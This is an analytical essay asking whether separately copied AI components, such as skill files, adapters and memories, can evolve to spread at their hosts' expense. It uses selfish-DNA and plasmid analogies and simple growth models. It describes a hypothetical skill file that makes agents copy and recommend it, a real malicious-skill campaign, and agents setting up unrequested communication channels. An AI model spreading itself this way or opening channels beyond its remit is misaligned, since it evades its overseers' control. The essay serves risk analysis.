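# Whether independent transmission alone is enough for selfish AI components to arise

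## Selfish elements in genomes and copied parts in AI systems

A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission at the expense of other genes in the same organism, even if it does nothing for the organism or harms it. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, trace the first reports to 1928, when the Russian geneticist Sergey Gershenson described an X chromosome in fruit flies that skewed the sex ratio towards females and noted that it might drive a population extinct. In 1945 the Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren wrote that certain surplus chromosomes in plants "need only be useful to themselves". Barbara McClintock's papers on mobile DNA in maize followed in the early 1950s. The subject received little attention until 1980, when Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick, and Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, argued in separate *Nature* papers that much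 of the DNA in complex organisms persists because it spreads well, regardless of its effect on the organism. Biologists now find such elements across the tree of life, as Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026) note in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*.

AI systems also have parts that people can copy separately from the rest of the system. People share prompts, publish small files of extra weights for other people's models, and install instruction files that strangers wrote. If DNA with its own route of transmission can spread while it harms its carrier, perhaps these parts can too. The open question is whether a separate route of copying is enough for that.

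### Two ways for DNA to spread at its carrier's expense

*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) broadly divides selfish elements into those that make extra copies of themselves within the genome and those that end up in more than their fair share of the sex cells.

Transposons make extra copies of themselves. In the copy-and-paste kind, the cell copies the transposon's DNA into RNA, an enzyme copies the RNA back into DNA, and the new DNA inserts itself elsewhere in the genome. The original stays in place, so the genome gains a copy. Most insertions do little damage, but some land in a working gene and break it. Ågren and Clark mention haemophilia and cancer among the diseases that researchers have linked to transposon insertions. According to *Individual Genetic Heterogeneity*, a review of human genetics, 45% of the human genome originates from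 transposons.

A driving chromosome is passed to more than the usual half of a parent's offspring. An animal has two versions of each chromosome and normally puts each version into half of its sex cells. In house mice, one version of chromosome 17, called the t-haplotype, is a driving chromosome. Presgraves and colleagues report that a male with one t-haplotype and one ordinary chromosome 17 passes the t-haplotype to 90 to 100% of his offspring. On the current account, the t-haplotype disrupts the signalling that moves the sperm's tail in all of the male's sperm. Sperm that carry the t-haplotype also make a protein that stays inside them and partly repairs the fault, so only the other sperm swim badly. Mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant. The balance between this harm and the transmission advantage leaves the t-haplotype in anywhere from 0 to about 30%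 of the individuals in a population. In maize, a plant with one copy of a driving chromosome called abnormal chromosome 10 passes it to roughly 70 to 83% of its offspring. Plants with two copies have fewer seeds and poorer pollen.

Most genes do not do this, because they all leave the body by the same route. A gene in a mouse reaches the next generation only inside a sperm or an egg, and under the fair lottery it has the same 50% chance as the version on the partner chromosome. It cannot change those odds, so it can leave more copies only if the mouse has more surviving young. The same is true of nearly every other gene in the animal, so their success rises and falls together with that of the body. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, take up a consequence that the biologist Egbert Leigh had pointed out. When one element gets round the lottery and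 harms the body, almost all the other genes lose by it, so selection favours any mutation among them that suppresses the element.

Ågren and Clark state as a rule that selfish elements need sex and outbreeding to spread. In a species that reproduces without sex, an element can reach only the descendants of the individual in which it first appeared. If it harms them, lineages without it outgrow them, and the element dies out with its carriers. Mating lets it enter new lineages. A harmful element therefore nearly always needs access to unrelated hosts to spread. Studies of transposons, surplus chromosomes and plasmids (small loops of bacterial DNA) support the rule.

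### What natural selection requires

Access to new hosts does not determine whether an element will change or get better at spreading. That depends on three conditions that Lewontin (1970) drew from Darwin in *The Units of Selection*: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, which could be cultural or genetic, and he concluded that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve".

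His own example is two strains of bacteria in a flask with more broth than they can use. One strain divides every twenty minutes and the other every thirty, and daughter cells divide at the same rate as their mother. If the strains start in equal numbers, after six hours the faster has doubled eighteen times and the slower twelve, so the faster outnumbers the slower by 64 to 1, although no cell has taken food from another. If both strains divided at the same rate, their proportions would not change. If each daughter's rate were random instead of inherited, the cells would not become faster over time, however many daughters the fast ones left.

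Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, found that the 1970 wording is too strict, because reproductive success does not have to be heritable. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height doesn't affect how many children that generation has. The version most people now use therefore requires variation in a trait, inheritance of that trait, and different numbers of offspring for different variants. Lewontin called these conditions "necessary as well as sufficient" in a 1985 text that the book chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes.

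Two of Godfrey-Smith's refinements matter for a process as irregular as file copying. The first is to measure reproduction by the number of copies produced over time. Every bacterium in the flask has exactly two daughters, whichever strain it belongs to, so counting offspring per individual would miss the difference between strains. The second is that inheritance does not require exact copies, only copies that are more like their source than like a random member of the population.

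### A skill file and its hosts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Its owner can give it a skill file, which contains written instructions and sometimes a short program. The agent loads the file when a task requires it. Suppose one such file contains instructions for turning a folder of receipts into an expense report.

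The skill file is a *component*, a part of an AI system that can be copied as a unit. Its *host system* is the AI system that runs it, together with that system's users and operators. The definition includes these people because they do much of the copying and can delete the file.

The skill file can reach new hosts in two ways. In *vertical transmission*, it passes to its host's successor, as when a firm clones its agent for a second office or moves the agent's whole folder to a newer model. In *horizontal transmission*, it passes to unrelated hosts, as when an employee posts it in a public collection and strangers install it in their agents. *Independent transmission* is the copying of a component into new host systems by any route other than copying the whole system around it. A file that can spread only vertically is like an ordinary gene, in that it does well only if its host does. Once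 the file is in the public collection, it will keep gaining hosts even if the firm retires the agent it came from.

The skill file is less constrained in this respect than either genetic example. Transposons and t-haplotypes travel inside sperm and eggs and depend on mating to reach new lineages. Plasmids are a closer match, since they can pass directly from one bacterial cell to another.

Horizontal transmission can also count against evolution by natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich point out that the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution involve vertical transmission, with a few parents and a branching family tree. They argue that natural selection weakens as AI developers borrow improvements from one another and the branches tangle. This is a good objection when the whole AI system is what evolves, but it has much less force for a borrowed part, which may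 have a clean line of descent from file to file even if the ancestry of its hosts is tangled.

A *selfish component* is one that spreads because of effects that reduce how well its host system works or persists. For example, a variant of the expense-report file might have an extra line that tells the agent to copy the file into every project it opens and recommend it in every report it sends. The copying and recommending slow the agent and clutter the reports, but they also spread the file to new hosts. A variant that spreads because it handles receipts well, and happens to contain a security hole, is not selfish in this sense. The hole harms its hosts but doesn't help the file spread.

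The definition is narrower than the biological one, which also covers elements that do the organism no harm, because selection acts differently on different kinds of harm. Scott and West discuss a driver in fruit flies that gains by disabling rival sperm. If the driver also weakens the fly, it loses out along with every other gene, so selection on the driver itself works against the damage. When the harmful effect is what brings the extra copies, selection in their model pushes the element towards more harm, until the loss of offspring cancels the gain. The self-promoting line resembles this second case, while the security hole resembles the first, since the file would lose nothing if the hole were repaired.

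Calling a gene or a file selfish does not imply that it has a mind. Bird (2019) notes in a footnote to *The Selfishness of Law-Abiding Genes* that genes are plainly not sentient and so cannot literally be selfish. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022) collects similar disclaimers from Richard Dawkins, who made the phrase "selfish gene" famous, and complaints from critics who think biologists should drop such language anyway. One of these critics, Godfrey-Smith, regards talk of little agents with agendas as a trap, useful in places but hard to stop. Such talk is more misleading with AI, because people already argue about whether AI systems have goals. Here "selfish" describes only how a file comes to have more copies, which does not settle that argument, and an agent that carries a selfish file may be as helpful as any other.

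### From genomes to AI, in three steps

Evolutionary arguments about AI have mostly concerned whole systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among developers meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because there are many AI systems, they differ, and the more successful ones shape later systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) summarizes this argument and adds that natural selection often favours selfish traits. It uses "selfish" to mean ruthless conduct, as in its example of AI managers that lay off thousands of workers, rather than a file that multiplies at its host's expense.

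Müller, Steels and Szathmáry come closer to the question about parts in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), where they warn that AI systems whose components can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Boudry replied that they overstate how near the danger is, but agreed that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be a grave threat. The three responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) by appealing to the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh accept that digital systems now contain replication, heredity, variation and selection, and ask for a reproducible way to determine when a particular deployment has enough of them to matter.

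The argument from selfish DNA is shorter than any of these:

1. Selfish genetic elements need a route of transmission that is at least partly independent of the organism's own reproduction.
2. Components of AI systems have such routes.
3. Therefore selfish AI components will arise.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the first makes independent transmission necessary for selfish elements, while the conclusion follows only if it is also sufficient. The mistake is easy to make because DNA already provides the other requirements, inheritance and variation. It copies with great accuracy and occasional errors; Boudry and Friederich cite a rate in complex cells of at most one mutation in ten billion base pairs per generation. Any stretch of DNA therefore has inheritance and a little variation even before it has an independent route of transmission, and a biologist explaining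 why the t-haplotype spread can leave both unstated. A skill file is not guaranteed to have either inheritance or variation.

If thousands of people install the expense-report file and every copy is identical, the file has a wide independent route but no variation for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich put most computer viruses in this position because they reproduce, some more than others, but have no source of variation. A virus may do damage and spread by doing it, so it can fit the definition of a selfish component, but somebody designed it that way. "Arise" in the conclusion can therefore mean either that a person releases a harmful file they designed or that harmful traits build up gradually without anyone designing them. Only the second resembles what happened in genomes.

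Or suppose that the copies do differ because users edit them, but each new owner rewrites the whole file. The self-promoting line then disappears within a copy or two, however much it helped the file spread. Or the line survives, but owners notice the clutter and most switch to a plainer version. In that case, variation and inheritance are both present, and selection favours the more useful file. All of these outcomes can occur when the file has an independent route of transmission.

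The argument needs two more premises: that copies of components keep their differences, and that some differences that harm the host gain a component more copies than they lose it. Even then, it would show only a pressure toward selfish components, which might not prevail. Lewontin called the drive of chromosomes like the t-haplotype a very powerful force, but noted that selection among whole organisms holds it in check, because carriers of two copies die or fail to breed. AI components face a different check, from the developers and platform operators who decide what to train, release, keep and delete. Unlike natural selection, these people can look for harmful variants and remove them on purpose.

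## What a separate route of copying makes possible, and what it leaves out

The claim that selfish AI components will "arise" can mean three things. In *harmful spread*, a component that damages its hosts reaches more and more of them. In *selection for harm*, a more harmful version of a component leaves more copies than a milder one because of the harm it does. In *cumulative adaptation*, this selection repeats over many rounds of copying, so that small improvements add up to an elaborate, undesigned way of exploiting hosts.

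Harm can spread without variation among the copies. A worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), like most computer viruses, can do harm through identical copies because its author designed the harm in advance. Genetics has a similar case in the synthetic selfish elements that Larracuente and colleagues mention, which researchers are developing to suppress pest species or change their traits. The designers decide what damage such an element will do before they release the first copy.

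Selection for harm cannot happen among identical worms, because it needs variants whose copies keep their differences. The harm must also gain a variant more copies than it loses. Cumulative adaptation requires this to happen repeatedly, with new variants still appearing after earlier ones have spread. Under selection for harm, a file that was harmless when somebody checked it can have harmful descendants. If harmful spread were the only possibility, every harmful component would have an author, and a file that passed one thorough check would stay safe.

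### How much transmission a harmful component needs

A small model shows how much copying by a separate route it takes to make up for a given amount of harm. Suppose that AI systems leave successors, such as clones or upgraded versions, once a week, and that a system without the component leaves one successor on average. A system that carries the component leaves only 1 − *s*, where *s* measures the harm. For each of those successors, the component also passes to *h* unrelated systems. One carrier this week therefore becomes

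(1 − *s*)(1 + *h*)

carriers next week, and a rare component spreads if this number exceeds 1.

If the harm reduces a carrier's successors by 10% (*s* = 0.10), *h* must exceed 0.11, or about one extra system for every nine successors. If the harm halves them, *h* must exceed 1, or one extra system per successor. If *h* is zero, the number is 1 − *s*, which is below 1 for any harm, so the component dies out. A separate route is therefore necessary for a harmful component to spread, and it is sufficient if somebody supplies the component and the route copies it often enough.

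Microbiologists use inequalities of this kind for plasmids. *Mobile Compensatory Mutations Promote Plasmid Survival* derives the minimum rate of transfer between cells that a plasmid needs to persist if it brings no benefit. This minimum rises in proportion to the burden the plasmid places on its host and to the host's growth rate. *A mathematician’s guide to plasmids* describes a "plasmid paradox", in which plasmids are widespread even though bacteria without plasmids should outgrow bacteria that carry useless ones. Fast transfer could explain this for some plasmids, but biologists lack reliable estimates of transfer rates in nature.

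A separate route of copying cannot explain the persistence of plasmids that have no means of transfer. These make up almost half of all plasmids, according to *Positive selection and compensatory adaptation interact to stabilize non-transmissible plasmids* (San Millan, Peña-Miller and colleagues, 2014), which studied one that reduced the fitness of its host, the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Further evolution removed this disadvantage, as the model requires when *h* is zero, but the plasmid still did not persist, because some daughter cells failed to inherit it. Only antibiotics, which favoured cells with the plasmid's resistance gene, made up for the loss.

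An AI component can be lost in the same way. If only nine successors in ten keep a skill file, and the file has no other way of being copied, it will dwindle even if it raises the number of successors by 5%, because 1.05 × 0.9 is 0.945, which is less than 1. Whether a component persists doesn't depend only on whether it is useful or harmful.

The model also assumes that the component is rare. As it becomes common, more of its transfers will reach systems that already have it. Developers may also find it and delete it, which the formula ignores. However, the formula makes all copying depend on the host having successors, which is too strict for a file in a public collection that outlasts its original host. If a carrier passes the component to *h* new systems a week whether or not it leaves successors, the total becomes (1 − *s*) + *h*. A component that left all its hosts without successors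 would disappear at once under the original formula, but under this one it could still spread if each carrier passed it to more than one new system a week.

### When the more harmful version wins

The expense-report file could have two variants. Variant A occasionally recommends itself in a report, which reduces its hosts' successors by 5% (*s* = 0.05) but brings it one extra host for every ten successors (*h* = 0.10). The number of A's carriers grows by a factor of 1.045 a week. Variant B copies itself into every project its agent opens, which reduces its hosts' successors by 20% (*s* = 0.20) but brings it one extra host for every two successors (*h* = 0.50). The number of B's carriers grows by a factor of 1.20 a week. If B started with one copy for every thousand of A, it would be as common as A in about 50 weeks.

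B first has to arise. If users edit their copies of A, frequent copying makes this more likely, because each extra copy is another chance for someone to make the change that produces B.

To beat A, B's extra harm must also bring enough extra spread. A version that does as much harm as B but has an *h* of only 0.28 has a growth factor of 1.024, so it spreads among systems without the component but loses to A. At this level of harm, *h* must exceed 0.25 for a variant to spread at all and about 0.31 for it to beat A. A component can therefore satisfy the inequality for harmful spread while selection favours a milder version.

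Suppose that A's harm comes from an instruction that wastes the agent's time and does not help A spread to new hosts. A version without that instruction has the same *h* of 0.10 and does no harm, so it grows by a factor of 1.10 and displaces A. The component becomes less harmful even though its route of transmission has not changed.

The link between harm and spread is easy to see in some parasites. Certain phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, burst the cell to release their offspring, so they can no longer pass to that cell's daughters. Huisman, Bernhard and Igler describe this as a trade-off between horizontal and vertical transmission. The review *The evolution of transmission mode* reports no known estimates of the genetic correlations that would measure such trade-offs, although they are common in theoretical discussion and biologists have often assumed that the link is general.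 For AI components, too, someone would have to show in each case that the harmful feature causes the spread to new hosts.

### How faithfully copies must keep the trait

B's advantage also depends on *copying fidelity*, the share of copies that keep the trait. Suppose that users who adapt B sometimes delete the self-promoting code and leave only the occasional recommendation, which turns their copy into A. Only the copies that remain B contribute to B's growth. B therefore stays ahead of A only if 1.20 times the copying fidelity exceeds 1.045, which means that more than 87% of B's copies must stay B.

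This is an instance of a rule in *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) for two genotypes, the fitter of which mutates into the other. The fitter type lasts only while its growth, multiplied by the share of its offspring that do not mutate, exceeds the same product for the other type. The calculation for B assumed that A copies perfectly. If 5% of A's copies failed to work, B would need a fidelity of only 83%.

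Below the threshold, B is lost less suddenly than the word "threshold" suggests. The table applies the two-genotype model to A and B while both are still rare among all AI systems.

| Share of B's copies that stay B | B's weekly growth factor | B's eventual share of all carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.19 | 92% |
| 95% | 1.14 | 61% |
| 90% | 1.08 | 23% |
| 85% | 1.02 | 0% |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0% |

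At 85%, the number of B copies still rises for a time, but A grows faster and B's share shrinks towards zero. At 80%, B cannot replace itself, so the number of copies falls. Bull and colleagues stress this distinction between losing to a rival and dying out. They also show that a variant never disappears if its rival sometimes mutates back into it, so B could stay in circulation at a low level if users often reinvent the edit that turns A into B.

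Byte-for-byte copying easily exceeds 87% fidelity but produces no new variants, while free rewriting may lose the trait. Selection for harm needs copying that preserves the trait but still allows some variation. Whether language models copy this way when they rewrite text needs to be tested.

Cumulative adaptation requires more accurate copying, because an elaborate trait has more parts to lose. The chemist Manfred Eigen found the threshold in 1971 while studying long genomes, in which every position can mutate. Suppose that B's advantage depended on several separate instructions, that each survived copying 99% of the time, and that losing any one turned B into A. With thirteen instructions, about 88% of copies would keep the full set, enough for B to persist. With fourteen, the figure would fall just below 87%, and B would lose to A. A single self-promoting sentence can therefore survive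 copying that is too inaccurate to preserve a strategy with many parts.

### Transmission route and harm in a bacterial virus

In 1991 Bull, Molineux and Rice tested how a virus's route of transmission affects the harm it does, using filamentous phages, whose transmission they could control. These phages suit the test because an infected bacterium releases thousands of new viruses without dying and also passes the infection to its daughter cells (vertical transmission). *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* (Shapiro, Williams and Turner, 2016) reports that the phages carried an antibiotic-resistance gene that benefited their hosts, and that they evolved to be more beneficial over repeated transfers to fresh cultures. In a follow-up, Bull and Molineux found that phages confined to vertical transmission stopped producing viruses. Some had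 lost parts of their DNA and persisted as plasmids, while others had joined the bacterial chromosome. *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* (Leeks, dos Santos and West, 2019) cites these experiments among the evidence that vertical transmission favours more helpful symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host).

Shapiro and colleagues repeated the test without the resistance gene. They grew M13 and its host *E. coli* on small plastic plates, with 18 populations in each group, and moved a sample of each population to fresh medium every day for 20 days. They added a different amount of uninfected bacteria to the samples in each group: none, about 1% of the starting bacteria, or about 50%. In another group, they removed the old bacteria each day and gave the phages only fresh hosts, so these phages could spread only horizontally. A control group of bacteria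 evolved without phages.

The phages that spread only horizontally, with new hosts guaranteed every day, did not become more harmful, although the usual theory predicts that they should have become the most harmful. When Shapiro and colleagues put them into the original strain of bacteria, it grew no differently than it did with the original phage or with none. The researchers detected no evolution in these phages, so harmful variants may never have appeared, or they may have appeared and gained nothing from the harm. The experiment also lasted only twenty days.

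Only bacteria in the 1% group, where the phages could use both routes, grew significantly faster than the original infected strain. With no fresh hosts, 15 of the 18 populations stopped yielding phages, even though M13 made the bacteria grow faster on these plates from the start. The researchers' calculations suggest that a helpful phage can vanish even when more than 90% of daughter cells keep it. The useful skill file was at risk from the same kind of gradual loss.

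Phages that had evolved alongside changing bacteria unexpectedly harmed the original strain, which grew more slowly and less densely than it did without infection. The bacteria that had evolved with these phages grew well. The researchers suggest that these bacteria had become tolerant of the phages, and that the harm to the original strain was a by-product of phages and hosts evolving together. If so, the phages were harmful to unfamiliar hosts but not selfish in the sense used here, because they did not spread by causing that harm.

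### Elements that travel separately and help their hosts

The plasmid pOXA-48 carries a gene for resistance to carbapenems, a group of important antibiotics, and transfers itself from one bacterium to another. In *Variability of plasmid fitness effects contributes to plasmid persistence in bacterial communities*, Alonso-del Valle, León-Sampedro and colleagues (2021) put it into 50 strains from the guts of patients at a Madrid hospital. They then compared the strains' fitness with and without the plasmid in competition experiments. On average, the plasmid reduced fitness by about 3%. It significantly harmed 14 strains and helped 7, and the effects ranged from a loss of more than 20% to a gain of almost 20%.

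Those strains had not carried the plasmid before. In *The distribution of fitness effects of plasmid pOXA-48 in clinical enterobacteria*, Fernández-Calvet, Toribio-Celestino and colleagues (2023) instead used a gene-editing tool to remove pOXA-48 from 35 strains that had carried it in patients. Only 4 grew significantly better without it, and for most the plasmid made no measurable difference. An element with an excellent route of its own can therefore be nearly harmless in most of the hosts where it is found. In the model, *s* depends on both the component and the host and can be negative, so the same skill file might slow one agent and improve another.

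Horizontal transmission can even favour helpfulness. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* (Shapiro and Turner, 2014) describes three ways this can happen. A single trait may both help the host and spread the symbiont. In the plasmid pB15, for example, stronger resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline goes with faster transfer between cells. Hosts may also favour better partners, as some leafcutter ants seem to do when they cultivate fungus that harbours more beneficial bacteria. Or the symbiont may feed on the host's toxic waste, so it multiplies faster the more it removes. In the paper's model, when one of these mechanisms is present, a larger supply of uninfected hosts can strengthen selection for helping. Vertical transmission can weaken that selection, because hosts that inherit the symbiont are no longer available for infection.

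Quides, Weisberg and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental evolution can enhance benefits of rhizobia to novel legume hosts*, looked for such a change in rhizobia, bacteria that live in swellings on legume roots and supply the plants with nitrogen. Seedlings pick them up from the soil rather than from the parent plant. The researchers paired two strains of bacteria with two kinds of plant, let the plants grow for four weeks, and moved bacteria from the roots to new seedlings, in most cases for 15 rounds. In one of the four pairings, the bacteria evolved to help the plants grow larger. These bacteria supplied no more nitrogen than before, so they probably took less from the plants. The benefit was present at four weeks, when the researchers collected the bacteria, but had gone by six. The evidence is modest, but the improvement evolved without any vertical transmission.

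Where horizontally transmitted symbionts do less for their hosts, Leeks and colleagues question whether the route of transmission is the main cause. Helping a host takes resources that a symbiont could use for its own growth, and the benefit is shared with every other symbiont in the same host. If the others are unrelated, a symbiont can gain from their help while contributing nothing. Horizontal transmission often brings unrelated symbionts together, but it doesn't have to. In the simplest version of their model, a host's survival rises in proportion to the help it receives and all transmission is horizontal. Symbionts then invest only a tenth of their resources in helping when ten unrelated founders colonise each host, but the maximum amount when there is a single founder.

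These cases show that independent transmission is not enough on its own to cause selection for harm, because it can also favor helpfulness. When people install skill files because they have seen them work well for others, they are choosing partners much as the ants seem to, and useful files will spread fastest as long as people can tell which files are useful.

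## Which parts of AI systems are copied separately from the system they run in

A skill file can spread to new systems because people judge that it worked well for others and install it. Other components spread without anyone judging them, so it matters what triggers the copying.

In *chosen copying*, a person, or an agent working for one, selects and installs the component. In *incidental copying*, the component is copied as part of something else, as when a programmer copies a project folder that happens to contain a skill file. In *self-caused copying*, running the component makes its host copy it, as would happen with the line in the expense-report file that tells the agent to copy the file into every project it opens.

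Only self-caused copying closely resembles the way a transposon spreads, which depends on what its own sequence does in the cell. A harmful component attached to something popular can also spread by incidental copying, but the harm doesn't cause the spread. In chosen copying, a component's effects help it spread only if they influence whoever is choosing.

The table lists the main kinds of component. The copying times are rough.

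| Component | What moves | What usually sets off the copying | Time per copy | Does the copy outlive its first host? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, including merged models | All the numbers a model learned | A developer's download, or automated software | Minutes to hours | Yes | Vertical to the developer's next version, horizontal to other people's systems |
| Adapters | A small file of extra weights | A user's choice | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but it needs a matching base model | Mostly horizontal |
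| Prompts and skill files | Text, sometimes with a short program | A user who pastes or installs it, or a site that collects skills | Seconds | Yes | Mostly horizontal |
| Agent memories | Notes the agent has saved | An owner who clones or moves the agent | Seconds | Only if the owner keeps the files | Mostly vertical |
| Messages between agents | Text | The sending agent's task, or the text itself | Seconds | Yes, if the receiver saves it | Horizontal |
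| Training text | Documents and model outputs | A developer who collects data | Weeks or months, until the next training run | Yes | Vertical or horizontal, depending on who trains on it |

### Open weights and merged models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, mainly on Hugging Face. The number of public model repositories there grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. A company that downloads a model runs it with its own prompts, tools and users, so the weights enter a new host, although they make up most of the resulting system.

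People also publish altered versions. They train a model further on new data (fine-tuning) or store its numbers less precisely so that it runs on smaller machines (quantization). They also merge models, which *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) defines as averaging the weights of several parents. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced such relationships among 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants in a family tree spanning five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports that a July 2025 dataset of about the same size contains 3.02 million recorded links between parents and derived models. One of the largest families descends from Alibaba's Qwen models. Constellation Research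 quotes a Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026.

Most published models hardly spread. According to theCUBE Research, about 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Engagement with a model also lasts only about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's spring report on open models (2026).

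Download counts overstate how often people choose a model. A small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, released years ago, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. theCUBE Research attributes such totals to software that already has the model built in. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025), which analysed 2.2 billion downloads, gives a more extreme example. Automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a model called OPT-125M, which hardly anyone uses. These incidental copies don't serve new users, so counting them as new hosts would greatly exaggerate *h*, the rate of horizontal spread in the earlier formula.

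### Adapters

An adapter changes a model's behaviour without changing the model's own weights. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, describes how a widely used kind, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, does this. In each layer it modifies, the base model multiplies its input *x* by a large table of weights *W*. The adapter adds a second term, so the output becomes

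*Wx* + *BAx*

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is the adapter's rank. Training changes only *A* and *B*.

A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix *W* contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, the median in Kliukovkin's census of 7,051 public adapters, adds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. An adapter file therefore takes up megabytes instead of gigabytes, and one server can keep a single base model in memory while it applies different adapters to different users' requests.

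The image-model site Civitai trained 868,069 adapters a month, according to a case study by Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, cited in *Customization under Fire* (2026). These were new adapters, and most may never have reached a second user. In Kliukovkin's census, 1% of adapters received 30% of the downloads. Users of sharing sites typically choose by preview images, titles and ratings, and *Customization under Fire* notes that they have no practical way to inspect an adapter's safety. Their choices therefore favour adapters whose results look good, and a harm that doesn't show in an adapter's pictures does little to reduce its downloads.

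An adapter can spread to fewer systems than a skill file because it has to fit its base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) tested a random sample of 80 adapters from Hugging Face made for two families of base model. Only 6 passed for the specified base model. The most common fault, found in 66% of the adapters that loaded, was that they had been made for a different base. Many of these would work well on the right base, so the result reflects compatibility more than quality. Most adapters in an image-generation service's records also ran with few models. According to *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), 786 of the service's 874 adapters ran with no more than two models, and only 5 ran with eighteen or more.

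This also limits vertical transmission. When a firm replaces its base model, it often has to abandon its adapters, even those that worked well. The firm can instead make an adapter permanent by adding *BA* to *W*, so every copy of the model includes it. The adapter then depends on the model for transmission, much like the phages that joined the bacterial chromosome in Bull and Molineux's experiment. Developers can also merge strangers' adapters into new ones, but *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) found that poor documentation makes it hard to know which are worth reusing.

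### Prompts and skill files

People copy prompts, including those that give a chatbot a persona, by pasting them, which leaves few traces to count. Skill files are easier to track because public registries list them. *Agent Skills* (2026) reports that skills.sh, a registry from which developers can install a skill with one command, had more than 40,000 skills by early February 2026. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that SkillsMP, which collects skill files from the code-sharing site GitHub, listed 1,640,440 on June 6, 2026. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found more than two million in their own snapshot of SkillsMP, which had grown fourfold in six months.

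These totals count files on offer, and SkillsMP lists a file whether or not a second person has ever used it. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) looked for copies by comparing 18,463 skills from skills.sh, each with at least 20 installs, with 23,199 skill files in 5,876 ordinary software projects, first by name and then by shared text. It found 3,709 copies, or 16% of the project files. The method misses renamed or heavily rewritten copies, so the true share is probably higher, but most of the other files appear to be the developers' own work.

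Zhu and colleagues found more overlap when they compared public skill files with one another. Of 137,470 files, 66.8% closely resembled at least one other, and 95.3% of the matching pairs had different authors. Some of these matches may be coincidental. Others come from accounts that republish strangers' skills in bulk, which is closer to incidental copying than to chosen copying. Without the ten accounts that published the most, the share is still 56.1%.

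Once a developer has installed a skill, the copy no longer depends on the original, so a skill can keep running in many hosts after its author has corrected or withdrawn it. Gao and colleagues found that adopted copies rarely take in later changes from the registry, and that 53% never change after adoption. They also could not retrieve 1,367 of the 19,830 skills they had selected, because the owners had deleted the source or made it private. Any project that had installed one of those skills earlier would still have it.

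Skills can bring other components with them. One version of a spreadsheet skill that Zhu and colleagues examined keeps the original instructions and adds one for the agent to read a second skill file. Anyone who copies this version also copies the added instruction.

Attackers exploited incidental copying in January 2026, when the ClawHavoc campaign put more than 1,200 malicious skills into the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that install the campaign's data-stealing program. Other authors had published very similar skills, but these usually lacked the malware, and in only three of the matches did both files contain it. The malware reached users because the skills carrying it appealed to them. Nothing in these findings suggests that stealing data led anyone to copy the skills further, so the malware spread without being selected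 for the harm it caused.

### Agent memories and messages

Lahiri (2026) explains in *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* that OpenClaw stores an agent's identity, tool instructions and memories in plain text files that the agent can read and rewrite. By default the agent wakes every 30 minutes, checks whether anything needs doing, and acts. A sentence in its memory can therefore influence the agent many times, but it does so by persisting in one host, not by being transmitted to another.

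Transmission happens when the owner clones the agent or moves its files to another model. OpenClaw works with Claude, GPT, Gemini and models that run on the owner's computer, so a memory can remain usable after a change of base model that would make an adapter useless.

The same text can also spread horizontally, through messages between agents. OpenClaw connects to services such as Slack and WhatsApp, so one agent can read what another has written and save part of it. Lahiri also describes agents that set up communication channels nobody had asked for. He presents these cases as illustrations, not systematic evidence, but each new channel would give text another way to reach other hosts. In ordinary use, an agent passes a sentence on because the task calls for it, so the sentence itself has little effect on how far it spreads.

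### Text that enters training sets

Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, including text that other models generated. This training can pass on a preference that doesn't appear in the text. bturtel's essay on natural selection in AI, *Darwin's LLMs*, describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers on what they call subliminal learning. A model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference.

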